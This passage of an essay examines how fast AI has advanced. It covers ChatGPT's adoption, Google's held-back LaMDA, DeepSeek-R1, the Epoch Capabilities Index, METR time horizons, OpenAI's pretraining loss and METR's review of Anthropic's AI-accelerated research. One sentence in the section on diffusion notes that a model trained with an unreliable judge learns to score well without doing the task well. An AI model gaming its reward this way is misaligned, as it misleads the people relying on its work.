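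These are rough numbers. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) also cites UBS but gives 123 million, described as "unique visitors" in one place and "active users" in another. The comparison with TikTok and Instagram is also loose, since opening a web page takes less commitment than installing an app. UBS estimated an average of about 13 million visitors a day in January. If that figure and the 100 million are both right, the average visitor used ChatGPT on about four days that month, so many people were probably just trying it out. Even so, ChatGPT passed one million users in its first week, the number Epoch AI now requires of a widely used model.

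### Does it matter that the research was old?

In January 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative" and that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models, according to Popular Science. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* (Carpenter, 2023) reported that he also called ChatGPT "well put together". He said he was correcting the public's impression of a unique technological breakthrough, not criticising OpenAI.

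LeCun worked for a competitor, but he was largely right about the research, and OpenAI's staff said much the same. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that the team hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

Carpenter replied that Meta had released similar models and people had disliked them. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from the summer of 2022, was sometimes incoherent or offensive. Galactica, a language model for science, produced such biased and inaccurate text that Meta took the demo down after three days. If several companies had the technology but only one made something that millions of people wanted to use, making it usable was itself an achievement, which Schumpeter would have called an innovation without an invention.

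It is harder to identify what OpenAI got right, because the company changed several things at once. Free public access was not enough, since Meta had offered that too. A well-tuned model wasn't enough either, since davinci-003 caused no similar stir. Fedus thought the conversational training data had made a big difference. But OpenAI never published a test in which, for example, people used davinci-003 through the same free chat page, so nobody knows how much of the success came from the model and how much from the page.

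### The chatbot that Google kept back

Google described a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in a paper ten months before ChatGPT came out. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes a transformer with up to 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. Pretraining took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips. Judging by the chips' speed, that was roughly as much compute as GPT-3 had needed. The team included Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer.

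LaMDA generated several possible replies to each message, discarded those it scored as unsafe, and ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were. It learned this scoring from crowdworkers' labels. It could also check facts using a search system, a translator and a calculator, which ChatGPT could not do at launch. Thoppilan and colleagues found that making the model larger improved its conversation quality but did much less for safety and factual accuracy. Training on the labels improved both, though LaMDA still scored below humans on each.

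Google opened LaMDA to the public only in August 2022, through an app that restricted people to a few structured scenarios. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees shortly after ChatGPT's launch that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in the company's other products. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, similarly pointed to worries about publicity and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages in 2016.

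Pichai gave a more technical reason on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026. He said Google had no complete version trained with human feedback, and that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" than Google could release. Pichai has an obvious interest in making the delay look prudent, but if he is right, the example weakens LeCun's argument. Training with human feedback was not new, but OpenAI had applied it thoroughly enough to release the result, and Google had not. The reception of Bard, a rival chatbot that Google built on a version of LaMDA and released in early 2023, also suggests that Google's caution had some basis. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that critics found Bard inaccurate and rushed.

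Pichai also said that Google began using transformers in its search engine almost as soon as it invented them, to interpret queries and web pages, and that they produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality at the time. Billions of people were therefore using transformers without knowing it well before November 2022. By a strict test of wide use, the transformer's breakthrough would have come when Google added it to search. People who date the breakthrough to 2022 are counting the moment when the public noticed language models.

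### DeepSeek-R1

The release of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also surprised the public, and this time markets reacted. On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a Wall Street stock. DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" and one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*.

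The training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was new mainly to the public. OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier but, unlike DeepSeek, had not published the details of its training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, came from one of the company's earlier papers. The usual algorithm needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

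DeepSeek first trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, without any human examples of reasoning. It reasoned well but was unpleasant to use, because its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then added several further stages of training, with examples of readable reasoning, general chat data and rewards for helpfulness. The scores, in per cent, show what those stages did:

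| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Difficult chat requests, with GPT-4 as judge (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The later stages hardly changed the mathematics score and lowered the science score, but they greatly improved how the model handled ordinary requests. OpenAI had done something similar between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

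R1's price probably alarmed investors more than its method did. DeepSeek announced that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1, depending on the task. Prices also reflect each company's profit margin, so the difference in running costs may have been smaller. Many investors also focused on DeepSeek's claim that it trained its base model, V3, for less than $6 million. But DeepSeek had published that figure in December, a month before the crash, and the figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek disclosed the even smaller cost of R1's own reasoning training only months later, in the peer-reviewed version of the paper.

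DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's parameters, which OpenAI did not do with o1. By the time the peer-reviewed paper on R1 appeared, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than any other open model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Other laboratories could use the parameters to study and adapt R1, so releasing them may have mattered more to research than releasing the app.

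Investors sold Nvidia because they feared that cheaper models would reduce the demand for chips. Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, argued that cheaper AI would probably mean more AI. So far he looks right. Nvidia provided more than 15 per cent of the US stock market's gains in 2025, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that Google's capital spending had risen from about $30 billion a year to about $180 billion. The fall in Nvidia's shares is good evidence that R1 surprised investors, but poor evidence of how much the technology had changed.

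### Why release dates mislead

A release date shows when a company chose to publish a technology, which may be much older. According to techyes, OpenAI was already developing GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out, and some staff wanted to wait and build the chatbot on that model instead. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the field seemed to the public to have moved from ChatGPT to a far better model in under four months, but OpenAI had finished pretraining ChatGPT's base model about a year earlier.

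The delay between developing a model and releasing it varies, so one can't date progress by subtracting a fixed number of months from the release date. OpenAI had convincing results with reasoning models more than a year before it released o1. DeepSeek published R1 soon after V3. Google described LaMDA more than a year before making it available for general use through Bard. If a company holds back one model for a year and releases the next at once, its progress will seem to stall and then leap, even if its researchers improved their models at a constant rate.

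Progress can also seem sudden when nothing is held back. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, explained why in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Matt Turck, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He thinks progress is fairly continuous, but that models became reliable enough for people at OpenAI to trust them with much of their work only around December 2025. An AI agent has some chance of making a mistake every few minutes, so the risk of a mistake grows the longer it works.

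Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. An agent that makes a mistake at 4 per cent of steps finishes the task correctly about 2 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate to 2 per cent raises its success rate to 13 per cent, and further halvings raise it to 37, 61 and 78 per cent. Someone who would only hand over a task that succeeds more than half the time would have no use for the agent until the fourth version. Strict scoring made GPT-3's arithmetic seem to improve abruptly in the same way.

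Dubois gave two other reasons why recent progress feels fast. OpenAI's engineers now use the models to write code for building the next ones, which speeds up their work. They have also extended reinforcement learning from problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, to ordinary professional tasks. The sense of a jump may therefore come from both steady improvement and some real acceleration. Dubois was speaking about work inside OpenAI, mostly programming, so people in other jobs may have reached the same threshold at another time or not yet reached it.

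### How long new technology takes to pay off

Historians who judge technology by its use care less about its launch than about how it spreads afterward. The economic historian Paul David wrote the best-known study of how slowly this can happen, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. David compared computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

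The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another 20 years to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners packed the machines close to it, often on several floors. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David estimated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the increase.

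If AI follows the same path as the dynamo, weak economic effects four years after ChatGPT are no reason to think it unimportant. But the same comparison could be used to defend almost any new technology, since one that never has large economic effects will also have weak ones in its early years. The dynamo's history is useful mainly as a reason to check whether companies are reorganising their work.

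In late 2026, AI use at work was widespread in the US, but most users did not use it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 per cent used it daily. The Census and Gallup figures are compatible because a survey of businesses counts a small shop as much as a large company, whereas a survey of employees gives large companies more weight. Employees may also use AI that their employer has not adopted.

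Neither figure is comparable to David's, because the share of factory power that came from motors measured how much of the work electricity did. A survey that counts anyone who used AI a few times in a year is more like a count of every factory that owned an electric lamp.

Effects on profit are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The share may not have grown because AI has little to offer the remaining companies, or because they have adopted it without reorganising their work around it.

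The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is limited because most of the money goes on imports. These gains come from the spending itself, so a country would get similar ones from building data centres that nobody used. David's comparison depends on whether workers produce more with AI, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

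The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Constantin reports that the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" and found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. This is compatible with Furman's 0.3 per cent, because Furman measured the construction boom and the panel looked for benefits from using AI.

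Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered an explanation the same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's very strong performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. In their view, a better model released next month would do little to help a hospital that has not yet worked out who is responsible for the model's mistakes.

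The comparison with the dynamo supports them, but an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, whereas an AI agent might be able to do some of the reorganising, or take over a whole task so that less needs to change. That depends on whether agents become reliable at open-ended work. DeepSeek's researchers considered this an unsolved problem in 2025, because a program can check a sum but not an essay, and a model trained with an unreliable judge learns to score well without doing the task well. Dubois thinks that OpenAI has since made considerable progress on such work, but he also said that the "last mile", fitting a model to a particular business, is often the biggest challenge. If he is right about the progress, the share of companies reporting an effect on profit should begin to rise. McKinsey published its figure in August 2026, eight months after the threshold he described,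 which gave companies outside the AI industry little time to change how they work.

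## Is AI progress slowing?

Whether AI models are improving more slowly depends on the measure, and companies' weak returns from AI are poor evidence either way. Scores on large collections of benchmarks have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for nearly three years, then fell steeply in 2026. It is much less clear whether each gain takes more resources than the last.

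### The disappointments of 2025

In late 2024, news reports began to claim that scaling was dead, meaning that companies no longer gained enough from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

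OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described it in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and many users were disappointed too. Their reaction depended a lot on which earlier model they compared it with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 scored 150.0, only 2.9 points more than o3, released four months earlier, but 23.8 points more than GPT-4. Models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already made most of that gain, so people who had kept up with them saw only the last small increase.

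The name also raised expectations, because each numbered GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. At that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI pretrained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics cards at the start of 2025 and that a 10²⁷-operation run would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed the cards to serve users and run experiments, and reasoning training could improve a model with less compute. Transformer therefore described a pause in scaling up pretraining, not an end to it, and OpenAI's results in 2026 suggest this was right.

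### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't show a long trend. The best models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores mean something different. The ECI gets round this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, with results for 264 models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners also have to compare people who sat different papers. It assumes that

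expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one with difficulty 0 and the other with difficulty 3. A model with an ability of 1 should score 73 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one. A model with an ability of 3 should score 95 and 50 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can therefore still share a scale, provided other models link their tests. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

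Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but the 26-point rise is too large to be explained by that error.

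The date of the change is less certain than its size. A separate analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. A breakpoint fitted to noisy data can easily be off by a few months, and laboratories had also begun using more reinforcement learning before they released anything called a reasoning model.

To check that the acceleration did not depend on the choice of trend line, Epoch AI's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for four measures and tested how well each curve predicted the later data. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best forecasts for three of the measures (the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a measure of task length). Reasoning models began with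 a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools, and laboratories had not concentrated on that kind of work. The result is weak evidence because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. But the researchers reasonably warned that skills such as writing a good legal strategy may not have improved as fast as the three measures that sped up. Those measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

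The ECI also has no natural unit. Its formula counts a rise in a model's score on a mathematics test from 50 to 73 per cent as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73 to 88 per cent, but nobody has shown that the two gains are equal in any other sense. The comment *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares this with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Researchers also write new benchmarks with the current models in mind. The comment therefore suggests that the acceleration of 2024 could be an artefact that the ECI shares with measures of task length.

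### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on programming and research tasks, then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50 per cent success. This length is the time a person needs for the task, and the model may need much less.

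Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original version combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. One set had 66 small steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another had research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours.

The fitted curve has roughly the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

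where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two figures imply a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed at 30 per cent of 20-hour tasks, and would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. It could sometimes do a very long task, but nobody could rely on it for a short one.

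The growth has been fast even so. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the horizons of successive leading models:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's analysis found a smaller acceleration of 40 per cent, starting in October 2024.

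Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a machine. A computer can multiply two 50-digit numbers instantly, and a language model may fail at a puzzle that a child solves in seconds. They also thought 50 per cent success was an arbitrary standard, and few employers would accept it. METR did find that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so human time is some guide to difficulty. But the result depends heavily on which tasks METR chose.

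The writer Nathan Witkin criticised METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR found many of its testers through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so the testers may not have been typical and had some reason to work slowly. If the recorded times are too long, METR's estimate of every model's time horizon is also too long.

This affects the level of the curve more than its slope. If every recorded time were double the true one, the true horizons would be half those reported, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of treating the human data. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts, and counting the failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between testers could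 change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it had, their shorter times would make the newest models' horizons look too short, and progress look slower than it was.

Another problem is that METR has run short of hard tasks. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the most difficult problems in the set. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the latest speed-up was real. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' capabilities were also getting harder to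 measure.

In 2025 it was reasonable to expect the faster growth to be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a comment from the time of GPT-5, argued that laboratories were quickly raising the compute they used for reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining. Once they reached it, that source of extra growth would stop, having moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The ECI kept rising at about the same speed until at least June 2026, so if the effect was temporary, it lasted longer than the comment suggested.

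### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published pretraining losses for 13 of the company's models. Loss does not depend on a choice of exam questions, so it can't become too easy the way a benchmark can. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.69, 2.48 and less than 2.23. Nearly all of the drop from GPT-4 to the latest models came in 2026, after a flat stretch that ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

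The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Pachocki had called AI progress "surprisingly slow". If he meant pretraining, his company's figures support that for most of the three years before, but they also show that the slow period had just ended when he spoke.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Going from 0.91 to 0.80 would have taken five years at the earlier rate and takes eight and a half months at the later one.

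OpenAI measures the loss on a sample of its own internal code that it keeps out of training, so copies of the code are unlikely to be in the training data. But the curve describes how well models predict OpenAI's code, and a company that trains on more code, or on code more like its own, would lower this loss without improving as much at everything else. The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Every model was tested on the same sample, so an unusually easy or hard passage would affect them all in much the same way, and only a more specific fault would produce a sudden bend.

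The change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o also makes the curve harder to interpret, because loss is measured per token. If the old tokeniser splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900 (both counts are invented), a loss of 0.91 per token on the old tokeniser adds up to 910 for the whole file, and a loss of 0.904 on the new one adds up to 814. The second model's total loss is about 11 per cent lower, though the per-token losses are nearly equal. OpenAI may therefore have made more progress between 2023 and 2024 than the published curve shows. The tokeniser change would not explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards.

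Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed dividing the total by the length of the file in bytes, so that companies with different tokenisers can compare results. Microsoft did not need to do this for its model MAI-2 Base, because the model uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test sample. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

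A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to get a lower perplexity. For example, suppose two models answer four questions with two possible answers each. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 every time, so it gets all four wrong, with an average loss of 0.80. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on three questions and 0.01 on the fourth. It gets three right, but its average loss is 1.23 because of its one confident mistake. Differences between real language models are rarely so extreme.

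Loss also doesn't reflect gains from later training, as with GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 provide newer evidence of this. According to thezvi, they have similar losses, but Epoch AI gives them ECI scores of 137.6 and 158.7.

It is also hard to say how big the fall in 2026 was, because nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach on this code. If that floor is 0.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.77 cuts the reducible loss from 0.40 to 0.27. With the exponent that Hoffmann's team found for ordinary text, a developer using unchanged methods would need about 14 times more compute for the same result. If the floor is 0.6, the developer would need about 44 times more. Equal steps on the graph represent more progress as the loss approaches the floor, so progress could be accelerating even if the graph shows a straight line.

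OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to its long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If so, the flat years were partly a period of investment that produced results later.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A lab's internal models are often months ahead of the ones it sells, so a change in the pace of progress should appear sooner in its own records. Anthropic let METR examine such records from mid-August to late October 2026. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute and efficiency, and interviewed about 15 staff. It published its conclusions on 5 November.

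The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, used to measure progress, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Allowing for other evidence and doubts, METR put the true speed-up on well-specified tasks at about twofold and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, though there was some disagreement within its team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

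METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was growing no faster than before. Some months before METR's report, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Todd suspected that Claude Mythos, a larger class of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, owed its strength to an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. METR's finding is evidence that such an increase does not explain the whole trend, but a one-off jump may still be part of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well. METR had rejected only a simple jump with no change in growth rate afterwards.

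METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research now accounts for most of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after the report came out. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not double theirs until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made later.

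The public scores support the dates. By Epoch AI's figures, the score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose about 22 points a year, roughly 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates are crude because they use only the first and last model in each period.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since METR says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. But they lead to different forecasts. Reinforcement learning can catch up with pretraining only once, whereas if AI is speeding up the research, better models might speed it up further. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop this within 12 months, but it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

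The different dates also suggest that the 2024 acceleration was not an artefact of the ECI's scale. If points had become easier to gain above about 130, Anthropic's models should have sped up when they passed that level. According to nostalgebraist's comparison, they did not speed up until about 147. Both companies may still have sped up mainly on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

Most of the evidence needed to check METR's explanation is not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought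 it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Diminishing returns

Progress can speed up while each gain becomes more expensive. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion one year and raises its best ECI score by 10 points, then spends $3 billion the next year and raises it by 20. Its annual gain has doubled, but each point now costs $150 million instead of $100 million. People who see diminishing returns and people who see acceleration may therefore both be right.

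The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano seem to hold a similar view of the recent acceleration. According to Naam's short summary in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This need not conflict with METR, which ruled out faster growth only in training compute, because companies also pay for researchers, experiments, and the chips that run their own AI agents. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI itself.

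At least one input to AI progress, researchers' work, may have strongly diminishing returns. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. If they were right, multiplying researchers' effective work by 12 only about doubled the speed of progress. People are bad at estimating how much more productive AI makes them, and METR found the answers hard to interpret. But a large gap between productivity and progress would be unsurprising, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

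Training runs have not been large enough to suggest that each gain needed a huge increase in compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less, according to IT之家's report on Jared Kaplan's December article. That is under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern. Ord has argued, however, that the cost of using AI agents has risen steeply along with the length of the tasks they can do, and that an hour's worth of work from some models now costs nearly as much as a person's. The newest abilities can become more expensive even while the price of matching an older model keeps falling.

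Naam's main argument rests on figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their own staff's AI agents succeed at real work tasks of various lengths. At 80 per cent success, the time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap was expected, because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had predicted from benchmarks.

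This is good evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do unsupervised at work. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because researchers choose what to delegate. If they give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, its success rate may hardly rise. Naam's adjustment deals with impossible tasks, but it probably can't fully correct for a gradual change in what people attempt.

Naam discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic. The objections from Marcus, Witkin and Lee predate that assessment and apply to it only in part, because METR compared one company's models on an index of many benchmarks and did not rely on time horizons. But Lee's complaint that benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with checkable answers still applies, and METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

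### Verdicts by measure

| Measure | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture | Slow: mostly refinements of the transformer | Still slow: hybrids are spreading, but none has taken over |
| Pretraining loss | Nearly flat at OpenAI | Falling about seven times faster |
| Benchmarks | Faster from 2024, mainly on checkable tasks | Still fast; Anthropic's models improving about twice as quickly as before |
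| Cost per gain | Mixed: larger pretraining runs disappointed, reasoning training was cheap | Unclear: spending is growing, but few outsiders can see on what |
| Use | Very rapid first trials | Widespread but mostly occasional, with little measurable effect on profits |

From 2023 to 2025 benchmark scores improved faster than the loss because laboratories were improving a stage of training that the loss does not measure. In 2026 the reverse happened. OpenAI's loss improved sharply relative to its trend, but the ECI and METR's capability index stayed on theirs. On 5 December METR published a possible explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises: models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with weaker pretraining could then keep up on benchmarks by making good use of long answers.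 A newer model that predicts each token better might gain less from writing more, so its benchmark score would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

The architecture row includes only publicly known designs. OpenAI credits its falling loss largely to long-term research, some of which may have led to unpublished changes in architecture. If so, historians may eventually date a new idea to a year that now seems to have had none. Most of the other rows cover models that a company has already trained, but the row for use also depends on how quickly customers adopt them.
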